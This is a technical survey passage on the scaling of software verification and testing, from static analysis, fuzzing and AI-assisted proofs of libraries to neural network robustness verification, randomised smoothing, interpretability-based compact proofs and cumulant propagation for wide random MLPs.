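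The other analyser, Zoncolan, traces data from untrusted sources to sensitive operations. It processed more than 100 million lines of code in under 30 minutes. It ran on every proposed change, which could amount to a trillion lines a day. According to Distefano and colleagues, it detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs, more than either manual reviews or outside researchers did.

The time people spent on the reports mattered as much as computing time. When Infer ran overnight, the team assigned developers 20 to 30 of the problems it found, and they fixed almost none. When Infer commented on new code during review, within about 15 minutes, developers fixed over 70% of the problems it reported, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same.

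This speed comes with a weaker guarantee than Astrée's. The team proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of their race detector reports only real data races (two simultaneous accesses to the same memory, at least one of which changes it). They gave up on proving that a program has none. They also counted about 11 bugs that Zoncolan was known to have missed. Analysing a program in pieces doesn't guarantee that analysis time grows linearly with program size, either. Francesco Logozzo, one of the paper's authors, listed "modular implies scalable" among the myths he planned to debunk in a keynote at the PLDI conference (2022). If a procedure's summary has to describe everything that happens in the procedures below it, summaries grow with the program and working in pieces saves less time.

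### Random tests against systematic ones

Testers face a similar choice between working carefully on each case and trying many cases. In 2014 Marcel Böhme and Soumya Paul asked when fast random testing beats a systematic method, such as symbolic execution, that never repeats itself but takes longer per test.

The model divides a program's inputs into k classes, such that either every input in a class reveals an error or none does. The systematic tester tries one input from each class, in an order unrelated to the classes' sizes, and takes c units of time per test. The random tester takes one unit per test and may hit the same class many times. Both test until the classes they have tried contain a share x of all inputs.

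The systematic tester tries x·k classes on average, which takes c·x·k units. For the random tester, a class containing a share p of the inputs is still untried after n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. It therefore adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected untried share. Whatever p is, this is at most 1/(2.72·n), where 2.72 is the base of natural logarithms. The k classes together add at most k/(2.72·n), which falls to 1 − x once n reaches k/(2.72·(1 − x)). Random testing is therefore faster on average if

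c > 1/(2.72·x·(1 − x)).

For x = 90%, this limit is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test that takes more than 41 milliseconds is not worth the time. The limit is about 37 for 99% and about 370 for 99.9%. These limits allow for the least favourable class sizes. If all classes are equally large, random testing is already more efficient when a systematic test takes more than 2.6, 4.7 or 6.9 times as long as a random one, respectively.

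The limit on c does not depend on the number of classes k, so it does not rise as the program grows. But the time per systematic test usually does, because longer paths give the solver more conditions to satisfy. Beyond some size, random testing therefore reaches a given x faster. If a solver takes ten seconds per test and a random tester runs a thousand tests a second, c is 10,000, and random testing is ahead until less than 0.004% of inputs remain in untried classes.

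The result depends heavily on measuring progress by the share of inputs. Suppose a program crashes only if a 32-bit input equals 123,456,789. Random testing takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average to find the crash, or about 50 days at a thousand a second, while symbolic execution finds it with one call to the solver. Finding the crash adds almost nothing to measured progress because only one input triggers it, but an attacker who reads the code can trigger it every time. Böhme and Paul suggest starting with random tests and switching to the systematic method when it is likely to find more errors per unit of time.

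### What more machines buy

Fuzzing is the main form of random testing for security. A fuzzer changes existing inputs at random, runs the program on each changed input and watches for crashes. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches, and keep inputs that reach new parts as starting points for further changes. This gives the fuzzer a small amount of white-box knowledge and adds little time to each run.

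In 2020, Böhme and Brandon Falk measured how fuzzing scales by running campaigns on almost 300 open-source programs, which took more than four years of processor time in total. With twice as many machines, they could find the same bugs in half the time. But finding more bugs in the same time took exponentially more machines, so each further bug could require doubling the number of machines. Code coverage followed the same pattern.

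If a bug appears in one run in a million, a fuzzer needs a million runs on average to find it, and a second machine halves the time. But once the fuzzer has found the common bugs, the remaining ones are rarer. Suppose a program has ten bugs that each appear in about one run in a thousand, ten that each appear in about one in ten thousand, and so on, with each group ten times rarer than the last. A million runs will reveal most of the first 40 bugs, but revealing about 80 takes ten billion runs, ten thousand times as many.

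Real programs may not have equal numbers of bugs at every level of rarity, so the exact rate will differ. Böhme and Falk also assumed that machines share work with no overhead, which favours fuzzing. Their result applies to a given fuzzer, but a better fuzzer, or a person who reads the code, may make a rare bug easy to find, much as importance sampling makes a rare event common in a simulated queue.

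### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot show that software meets such a requirement. By the rule of three, the test would need to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 34 years with ten thousand copies running in parallel. If a failure occurs, the engineers have to fix the program, and most of the earlier evidence no longer applies to the new version.

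Voting between separately written versions doesn't solve this problem, because engineers can't assume that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli also considered a reliability growth model, which extrapolates the failure rate from the lengthening intervals between failures as engineers remove bugs. But to reach such low rates without a huge extrapolation, engineers must wait for failures almost as rare as the target.

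Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by Bayesian reasoning. If a tester initially considers all failure rates equally plausible and a program then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). The program therefore has only a 50% chance of surviving another t hours. To justify more confidence, the tester would need a strong prior belief in the program, based on something other than the test. Certification rules for aircraft software therefore regulate how engineers develop and check the code instead of requiring a measured failure rate.

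These arguments show the limits of black-box testing. Astrée's 80-minute analysis covered all inputs to a flight control program, but it checked only for run-time errors, and a program without such errors can still move the wrong control surface.

### The price of a proof

A full proof of correctness establishes that code does what a separate specification requires for every input. Programmers write the proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a microkernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and processor time. The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). CompCert, a C compiler proved to translate programs correctly,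 needed about eight lines of proof per line of code, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

At seL4's rate, verifying 100 million lines of code would take 230,000 person-years, assuming that effort grows only in proportion to code size. In 2015, Daniel Matichuk and colleagues examined thousands of lemmas from the seL4 project and other proofs and found that a proof's length grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement, counting all the definitions it relies on. Proving twenty small statements therefore takes much less work than proving one that is twenty times larger, and a system built from separate parts with simple interfaces takes less work to verify. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues treat better estimates of proof effort and generating code and proof together as ways to verify larger systems.

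Peter O'Hearn, whose research led to Infer, favours what he calls "pay as you go" verification. His *Formal Methods at Scale* contrasts it with projects that must specify many interfaces and finish complete proofs before they yield any benefit.

Language models have since reduced the effort of writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that proof writing suits them especially well because the checker rejects any invalid proof, so a model can make mistakes and try again. In early 2026, Ilya Sergey used Claude to help verify a safety check in the programming language Move (Lean, 2026). The 39,000-line proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey still had to devise the new proof strategies.

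### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes widely used software. Its users write a small test program for each part of a library they want to fuzz, and this program passes random inputs to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of these tests into statements to prove.

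EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The proofs apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, running with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of the processor and Linux. The proof checker Rocq verified the proofs.

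Fuzzing and proof thus targeted the same kind of failure in the same programs. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no feasible number of test runs could cover a noticeable share of them. The proof work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes, and produced 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*). That averages about 750,000 lines per test program, nearly four times the length of the entire seL4 proof.

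The seL4 proof, however, shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas these proofs show only that the test programs do not fail in certain ways, so an image decoder that turned every picture black could satisfy them. They also don't cover parts of a library that no test program reaches, or versions compiled for other processors. Some proofs hold only for patched code, because Claude fixed bugs it found. Anthropic also published specifications for programs it could not prove safe. The drop in cost is still very large, since nobody had verified anything like this number of ordinary libraries by hand.

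Proofs of stronger properties followed within weeks. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to verify the core library of the messaging system Signal, again at the level of machine code. The proofs cover how two users agree on a secret key and keep changing it, so that an attacker who steals one key cannot read earlier messages and loses access to later ones once the users have recovered. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in the Lean language. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the properties to prove, and no proof checker can confirm that these descriptions are the right ones.

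### What a proof leaves out

Those 26,000 lines are three times as long as seL4's code, and a mistake in them could make the proofs worthless. Keles (2026) raises this as a general objection in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. A proof makes a claim about all inputs, so an error in the specification, the model of the machine or the checker can undermine it entirely, whereas anyone can confirm a bug report by running the program on a single input. Keles wants engineers to speak of verified properties of software instead of verified software. He also points out that the need for trust used to be less of a problem, because a few expert groups wrote proofs slowly and others reviewed and built on them. AI produces far more proofs than people can review in that way.

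In two studies of verified software, researchers found no errors in what the proofs covered. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. They used about six years of processor time on CompCert, a verified compiler. They found errors in early versions, but only in parts that the proof did not cover, and could not make the verified part of any version produce wrong code. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs, all in the specifications, the verification tools or the unverified code that connected the systems to the outside world.

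More recent cases are similar. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, discusses a flaw in a cryptographic system for proving that a computation was correct. Engineers had verified only certain parts of the system. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes flaws in cryptographic libraries made by Cryspen, which advertises formal verification. Cryspen disputed the criticism in a response about the strengths and limits of formal verification.

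The objection is therefore sound, but it is weaker when the specification is much shorter and clearer than the code. "The program never reads outside its memory" takes a few lines to state precisely and applies to almost any program. Keles gives user interfaces as an example of the opposite, because no formula defines what is correct for them. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, most of the difficulty moves to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. This problem is severe for neural networks, because the behaviour their developers want seldom has a formal definition.

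Working on compiled code, as the library and Signal projects did, removes the need to model the programming language or trust the compiler, though the proof still needs a model of the processor. Another approach is to test the model. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy functions from CPython, the standard program for running Python code, into Lean. Before trying to prove anything about a copy, the agents compared it with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. By November 2026, a second agent had accepted 4,071 functions, and about 16% of CPython was complete. The work had produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt memory.

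Comparing a copy with the real Python function on random inputs can miss rare differences. If the two agree on 30,000 independent random inputs, the tester can be 95% confident only that they differ on fewer than one input in 10,000. A theorem about the copy holds for every input, but it may fail for the real function on any input where the two differ.

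## Guarantees for a neural network: proof or random noise

Developers can seldom write down exactly what a neural network should do, but they can state some properties precisely. One is robustness, which means that no small change to a given input changes the network's answer. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that image classifiers often lack it, because a change too small for a person to see can make them give a wrong answer. Such changes can be extremely rare among all small changes, so trying random ones is a poor way to rule them out. Researchers have instead tried to prove robustness from the network's weights, or to build a classifier whose robustness can be guaranteed from answers to inputs with random noise added.

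### Exact verification

Most of the proofs concern networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). It is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly determine whether an allowed input with that pattern leads to a wrong answer. But n neurons have 2ⁿ possible patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

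Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of neural networks with ReLU units is NP-complete, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. A simplified version of their proof turns a logical formula into a network. Suppose a clause requires at least one of x, y and z to be 1. For inputs of 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z) equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. The sum of these expressions over m clauses reaches m only if the input satisfies them all. Inputs between 0 and 1 could also make the sum reach m, so a second output adds up x − max(0, 2x − 1) for every variable, which gives zero only if each variable is exactly 0 or 1. Determining whether the network can output m and 0 together therefore determines whether the formula has a solution.

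Many practical cases are easier than the worst case. The Reluplex tool splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when it cannot make progress otherwise. Katz and colleagues tried it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. For 41 of them, it proved that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This took 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, and the tool timed out on the other four.

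The time also depended heavily on how large a change the proof had to cover. For one network and one input, Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds to prove robustness to changes of up to 0.01 in each coordinate, 22 minutes for 0.05 and four hours for 0.1. The time increased because a wider range of inputs leaves more neurons that could be either active or inactive.

### Bound propagation

A much faster method calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer, without splitting into cases. It is a form of abstract interpretation. Consider a network with one input x between −2 and 2, two neurons and one output:

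a = max(0, x + 1), b = max(0, x − 1), y = a − b.

The output is 0 when x is below −1, 2 when x is above 1, and x + 1 in between, so its true range is 0 to 2.

With plain intervals, a lies between 0 and 3 and b between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 3. As with the false alarm in the software example, the intervals do not record that a and b depend on the same x.

Linear bounds keep that information by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines in x. Over the allowed range, a is never above the line (3x + 6)/4, which joins a's values at the two ends of the range, and b is never below (3x − 3)/4. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels x and gives y ≤ 9/4. A similar calculation gives y ≥ −1/4.

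| Method | Range found for y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 3 |
| Linear bounds | −0.25 to 2.25 |
| Linear bounds after one split | 0 to 2 |

If the classifier's answer changes only when y exceeds 2.5, the linear bounds prove that it is robust, but the intervals do not. The lower line for b could have had any slope from 0 to 1. A slope of 0 would have given an upper limit of 3, no better than the intervals, so modern tools search for slopes that give tighter bounds.

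Interval bounds take about as much computation as two runs of the network, whatever its size. Tools that find linear bounds usually trace each neuron back through all earlier layers, which takes up to about one run per neuron. That is on the order of L²n³ operations for a network with L layers of n neurons, compared with up to 2^(Ln) cases for the exact method.

The ranges become looser with depth. Suppose two neurons hold p and q, each between −1 and 1. The next layer computes p + q and p − q, and the layer after that takes the sum and difference of those. The results, 2p and 2q, lie between −2 and 2, but intervals give −4 to 4. If the pattern repeats for 20 layers, with constants that keep every neuron active, the intervals end up 1,024 times too wide. Linear bounds would be exact here, because they lose precision only at neurons that could be either active or inactive. A real network has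 many such neurons, and loose ranges in one layer leave more of them in the next.

Branch and bound reduces the looseness. If the bounds are inconclusive, the tool picks an uncertain neuron, treats its two cases separately and calculates new bounds for each. Suppose the answer in the example changes when y exceeds 2.1, so the limit of 2.25 is too loose. If b is inactive, x is at most 1 and y equals a, which is at most 2. If b is active, so is a, and y = (x + 1) − (x − 1) = 2. One split completes the proof. In the worst case the tool must still check 2ⁿ cases, but it can skip the rest of a group as soon as the bounds settle that group.

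### The 2025 verification competition

Developers of these tools compete every year on a common set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools are converging on linear bounds with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of the roughly 2,700 questions in the main track, or about 95%, by finding either a proof or a counterexample. However, 40% of those questions concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the main track's problems and on the vision transformer and VGG-16 problems from a second track.

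| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per question | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 175 of 200 |
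| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average, at most | 18 of 18 |

Reluplex took days on the aircraft networks in 2017. Three tools have now settled every question about them in under two minutes each.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, but some of its questions allowed a change to only one pixel. The transformers had to withstand a change of 1/255 in every pixel value, and their attention layers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The shares for the transformers, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet understate what the tools can do, because the problem setters had removed cases that simple bound propagation could prove. However, the transformers had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly, and their developers had trained them to resist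 attacks.

One entrant, SobolBox, relied on sampling. It runs the network on evenly spread quasi-Monte Carlo points, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports "safe" if it finds no violation. For the sentence classifiers, α,β-CROWN found 647 counterexamples and SobolBox found 215. When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences in the counterexamples they checked, they judged 403 of SobolBox's answers on this set incorrect, mostly because it reported "safe" when a counterexample existed. On another set, made of logical formulas encoded as networks, SobolBox found 10 of 50 hidden counterexamples, while three of the proof tools found all 50 and proved the other 50 networks safe.

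Proof tools also make mistakes. Kaulen and colleagues included 50 questions about a single network, all of which had counterexamples, some designed to be hard to find. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed this set, found a counterexample for every question. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, wrongly answered "safe" to 12 questions, and CORA did so for 18. The organisers would eventually like tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as proof checkers do for ordinary software.

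These networks are tiny compared with current AI models. At a session in January 2026, VNN-COMP cited models that control robots from images and instructions as one reason to verify neural networks. Such models often have billions of parameters, and a robot's instructions have no obvious equivalent of "a change of 1/255 in each pixel".

### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives guarantees for large image classifiers without analysing their weights. Its method starts with any classifier, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value of an image, and records the classifier's answer. It repeats this many times, and the most common answer becomes the output of a new, smoothed classifier.

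Suppose the original classifier answers "cat" on a share p of all noisy copies of an image, where p is more than one half. An attacker who alters the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. We can find how far the attacker must move the cloud before "cat" loses its majority by considering the worst-case classifier consistent with p. This classifier answers "cat" everywhere on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction. No other region containing a share p of the cloud loses its share as fast when the cloud moves that way.

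Along any one direction, the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The boundary is therefore at a distance of

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

from the image, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. When the image reaches the boundary, exactly half of the noisy copies are still on the "cat" side. The smoothed classifier's answer therefore cannot change within a distance R, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. If p is 84%, R is about σ, and if p is 97.7%, R is about 2σ. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from p alone.

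The formula does not include the size of the network or the dimension of the input. As with Monte Carlo integration, a larger network makes each run take longer but does not increase the number of runs needed.

### The ceiling on the radius

The share p is unknown and has to be estimated by sampling, which limits the radius. In the best case, the classifier gives all n noisy copies the same answer. The lower limit on p is then the value at which the chance of this, pⁿ, is 0.001, so p = 0.001^(1/n). This is the same reasoning as the rule of three, but with 99.9% confidence instead of 95%. With 100,000 runs, the limit is 0.999931, and Φ⁻¹(0.999931) = 3.81. So 100,000 runs cannot certify a radius of more than 3.81σ, even if the original classifier gives the same answer to every possible input.

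Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to do 100,000 runs on each image from ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The other times in the table assume the same speed.

| Noisy runs | Largest radius at 99.9% confidence | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1 second |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 110 seconds |
| 10 million | 4.83σ | 3 hours |
| 1 billion | 5.68σ | 13 days |

Using a hundred times as many runs adds only about one σ to the certified radius, and each further hundredfold increase adds less. Increasing σ raises the maximum radius much faster, but the extra noise makes the images harder to recognise. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 covers changing a single value from black to white, or a hundred values by 0.1 each. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of ImageNet images, and right with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49%. With σ =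 1, it was right on only 44%, and certified a radius of 3 on 12%. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the 49% to 71% by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before classifying.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, and the original may still change its answer after a tiny alteration to its input. A user therefore has to deploy the majority vote, which takes many runs per prediction. With 100 runs, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 runs, it abstained on 1%. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Bound propagation gives a guarantee without this chance of error, and it applies to the unmodified network.

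### Many small changes at once

The dimension d matters if an attacker may change every pixel slightly, even though it doesn't appear in the formula for R. A change of ε in each of d values has a total length of ε·√d. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so a change of 8/255 in each, which is hard to see, has a length of about 12.2. Certifying that radius with 100,000 runs would need σ to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise much in images that noisy.

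In 2020, Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that any noise distribution, Gaussian or not, that protects against changes of ε in each of an input's d values must have a standard deviation of order ε·√d in nearly all of them. Aounon Kumar and colleagues separately proved similar limits on the radius the same year.

Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images can also tolerate more noise. Going from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels multiplies the number of values by 16 and the length of a uniform small change by four. But a classifier can offset this by averaging blocks of 16 neighbouring pixels, which divides the noise by four. The limit is therefore most serious when additional inputs carry new information rather than finer copies of the same picture.

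For a small network, a proof is usually the better choice because it takes seconds and covers the actual network. Smoothing is practical for much larger classifiers, and in 2019 it was the only certified defence that had worked on full-resolution ImageNet. The point at which smoothing becomes the better choice depends less on the number of parameters than on how many neurons the allowed input changes leave uncertain.

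### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Bound propagation uses a network's weights but no understanding of what the network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm that a trained network uses. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much such understanding can shorten a proof. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible sequences. The researchers aimed to prove a lower limit on this accuracy over all sequences, not only near one input.

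The team first studied one model in detail. Its attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so the largest number usually dominates. The layer then copies whatever it attends to. The other parts of the model contribute very little. The same description fitted the other models, so the team could use its 102 proof strategies on all of them.

| Strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy, on average |
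|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The cubic strategy is named for its number of cases, which grows as the cube of the vocabulary size. Because attention takes a weighted average, a model that is correct on sequences containing only the largest number, the last number and one other is also correct on sequences that mix several others. The strategy therefore has to consider at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of numbers. Each additional position in the sequence multiplies the work of running the model on every sequence by 64, while the work of the cubic strategy grows only with the square of the length.

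The sub-cubic strategies also use the description of how the model works. For example, they treat every number well below the largest as if it were the most harmful one, and replace the table of attention scores with its one dominant pattern. This shortens the proof by another factor of 16 but lowers the proven accuracy, which also depends heavily on the details of the strategy. Without one trick for separating an average effect from the variation around it, the proven accuracy falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, and some strategies of similar length prove almost nothing. For proofs of the same length, the bound was generally tighter for models that fitted the description more closely, so the tightness of a bound can be used to measure how accurate an explanation is.

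If certainty is not required, sampling still usually gives a higher accuracy bound on this task than the cubic proof does for the same amount of computation. A program that calculates only what the answer depends on needs about 25,000 operations per sequence, based on a direct count from the model's dimensions. The cubic proof takes 34 million operations, enough to test about 1,300 random sequences. For a model that is right 99.92% of the time, that many tests would typically show, with 95% confidence, that its accuracy is above 99%. The proof guarantees an accuracy of only about 95%. Its operation count also leaves out the researchers' work in understanding the model.

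### Unexplained noise

The main obstacle to shorter proofs was the part of the model that the explanation left out. The dominant pattern in the table of attention scores was about 620 times stronger than the next one, so ignoring the rest should do little harm. But calculating that table means multiplying several matrices together, which the shortest proofs avoid. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless.

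A sum of 100 independent errors, each +1 or −1, has a typical size of 10, but a proof that uses no information about how the errors are related has to allow for 100. Multiplying matrices or adding layers can make this gap much wider. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a neural network. If so, better interpretability would not be enough to produce short proofs for deep networks.

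In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues extended the method to small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to judge any explanation of how a network works, since a good explanation should yield both a short proof and a tight bound.

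Also in 2024, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues examined a transformer that adds numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. They found that its ReLU layer in effect performs numerical integration, with each neuron contributing one rectangle to the area under a curve. Because the error of this kind of approximation is known, they could bound the layer's behaviour in time proportional to its number of parameters.

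All these models are far smaller than the image classifiers in the verification competition, and each performs a task with a known correct answer. For the errors that no explanation covers, Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect instead of assuming the worst case. Such an estimate could stay accurate through many layers, but it would not guarantee anything about a particular network.

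## Wide random neural networks: an estimate from the weights that beats sampling

Estimating the typical effect of many small errors, instead of allowing for the worst one, works well for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated the average output of such networks without running them. For wide networks with few layers, this took far less computation than sampling to the same accuracy. ARC, where the researchers work, calls an average deduced from a network's weights a "mechanistic estimate".

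### One network, many inputs

The networks are fully connected multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The input, the output and each of the L hidden layers consist of n numbers, so n is the width. Each layer multiplies its input by an n × n matrix of weights, and each hidden layer then applies an activation function, usually a ReLU, to every result. The researchers draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. This is a standard way to set up a ReLU network before training, and it keeps the activations about the same size from layer to layer. Each input consists of n independent standard normal numbers, and the task is to estimate the mean of each output over all inputs.

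Much of the theory of wide random networks fixes the input and averages over the random weights, which physicists call an annealed average. Wu and colleagues instead fix the weights and average over inputs, which is a quenched average. The annealed average of an output is zero, because each weight in the last layer is as likely to be positive as negative. But in a particular network with one hidden layer, the mean output is typically about 0.8 above or below zero, and only that network's weights determine which. Wu and colleagues do average over many random networks when they measure the algorithm's squared error, so their guarantee is for the average case.

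The variance of an output is of order 1, so sampling needs about 1/e² runs to reach a typical error of e. At a fixed depth, each run takes on the order of n² operations, for a total on the order of n²/e².

### The method on a tiny network

The algorithm, cumulant propagation, describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations are from being normally distributed. The algorithm starts with the input distribution, which is known exactly, and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. It keeps only cumulants up to some order K.

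Consider a network with two inputs, two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second:

a = max(0, x₁), b = max(0, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂), y = max(0, a − b).

With K = 2, the algorithm tracks means, variances and covariances.

| Quantity | Mean | Variance | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ | 0 each | 1 each | 0.6 |
| a and b | 0.399 each | 0.341 each | 0.15 |
| a − b | 0 | 0.382 | |
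| y | 0.247 | | |

The first row follows from the weights alone. The second row uses the fact that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation s has a mean of 0.399·s and a variance of 0.341·s² after a ReLU. The covariance after the ReLUs is approximately the covariance before them multiplied by the average slope of each ReLU. A ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so each average slope is ½ and the new covariance is 0.6 × ½ × ½ = 0.15. The variance of a − b is then 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15. In the last row, the algorithm treats a − b as a normal variable with standard deviation 0.618, which gives y a mean of 0.399 × 0.618.

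The correct mean is 0.178, so the estimate is 38% too high. With K = 1, the algorithm keeps only the average variance and ignores covariances, which gives a worse estimate of 0.329. Part of the error with K = 2 comes from the slope rule, since the true covariance of a and b is 0.180. The rest comes from treating a − b as normal. On 35% of inputs, both neurons are inactive and a − b is exactly zero, but a normal variable is almost never exactly zero.

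The method makes both approximations only after the first activation function, because a weighted sum of normal inputs is exactly normal. It therefore gives the exact mean output of a network with one hidden layer, even a trained one. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) gives exact formulas for the mean and variance in that case. On the paper's test cases, estimates of the mean from 10,000 Monte Carlo runs still had a typical error of about 0.0006.

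### Why width helps

In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of activations with random weights of either sign. By the central limit theorem, this sum is close to normal even though the activations are not. Suppose y in the example depended on 256 independent first-layer neurons, with weights of equal size and alternating sign. Treating their sum as normal would give an error of about 0.04% in the mean of y. That error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the squared error shrinks as 1/n².

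Correlations also shrink as the network gets wider. Two neurons in the same layer have unrelated weights, so the correlation between their weighted sums is typically about 1/√n, or 0.06 at width 256. The slope rule is then 2% too low, compared with 16% in the example, where the correlation was 0.6.

Wu and colleagues proved limits on the typical size of every cumulant of the weighted sums in a layer, for networks with polynomial activation functions. In the last column of the table, the constants in these limits are set to one.

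| Cumulant | Order of its typical size, at most | At width 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of one neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of two neurons | 1/√n | 0.06 |
| Third order | 1/n | 0.004 |
| Fourth order, four different neurons | 1/n^(3/2) | 0.0002 |
| Fourth order, neurons repeated in pairs | 1/n | 0.004 |

With K = 2, the largest cumulants that the algorithm ignores are of order 1/n, so its mean squared error is of order 1/n². For general K, the error is of order 1/nᴷ.

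For K = 3, ignoring the paired fourth-order cumulants in the last row of the table would leave a squared error of order 1/n², which is larger than the target of 1/n³. When K is odd, the algorithm therefore also tracks the total of the paired cumulants of order K + 1, which is a single number. For K = 3, this number measures how much the squares of the activations rise and fall together, beyond what the covariances explain. For K = 1, it is the total of the variances.

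ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes algorithms of this type as alternating between "deduction", which carries out one step of a calculation exactly, and "projection", which simplifies the result before it becomes unmanageable. Here, the simplification consists of dropping terms that contribute too little to justify the computation they need. (In practice the algorithm combines the two steps.)

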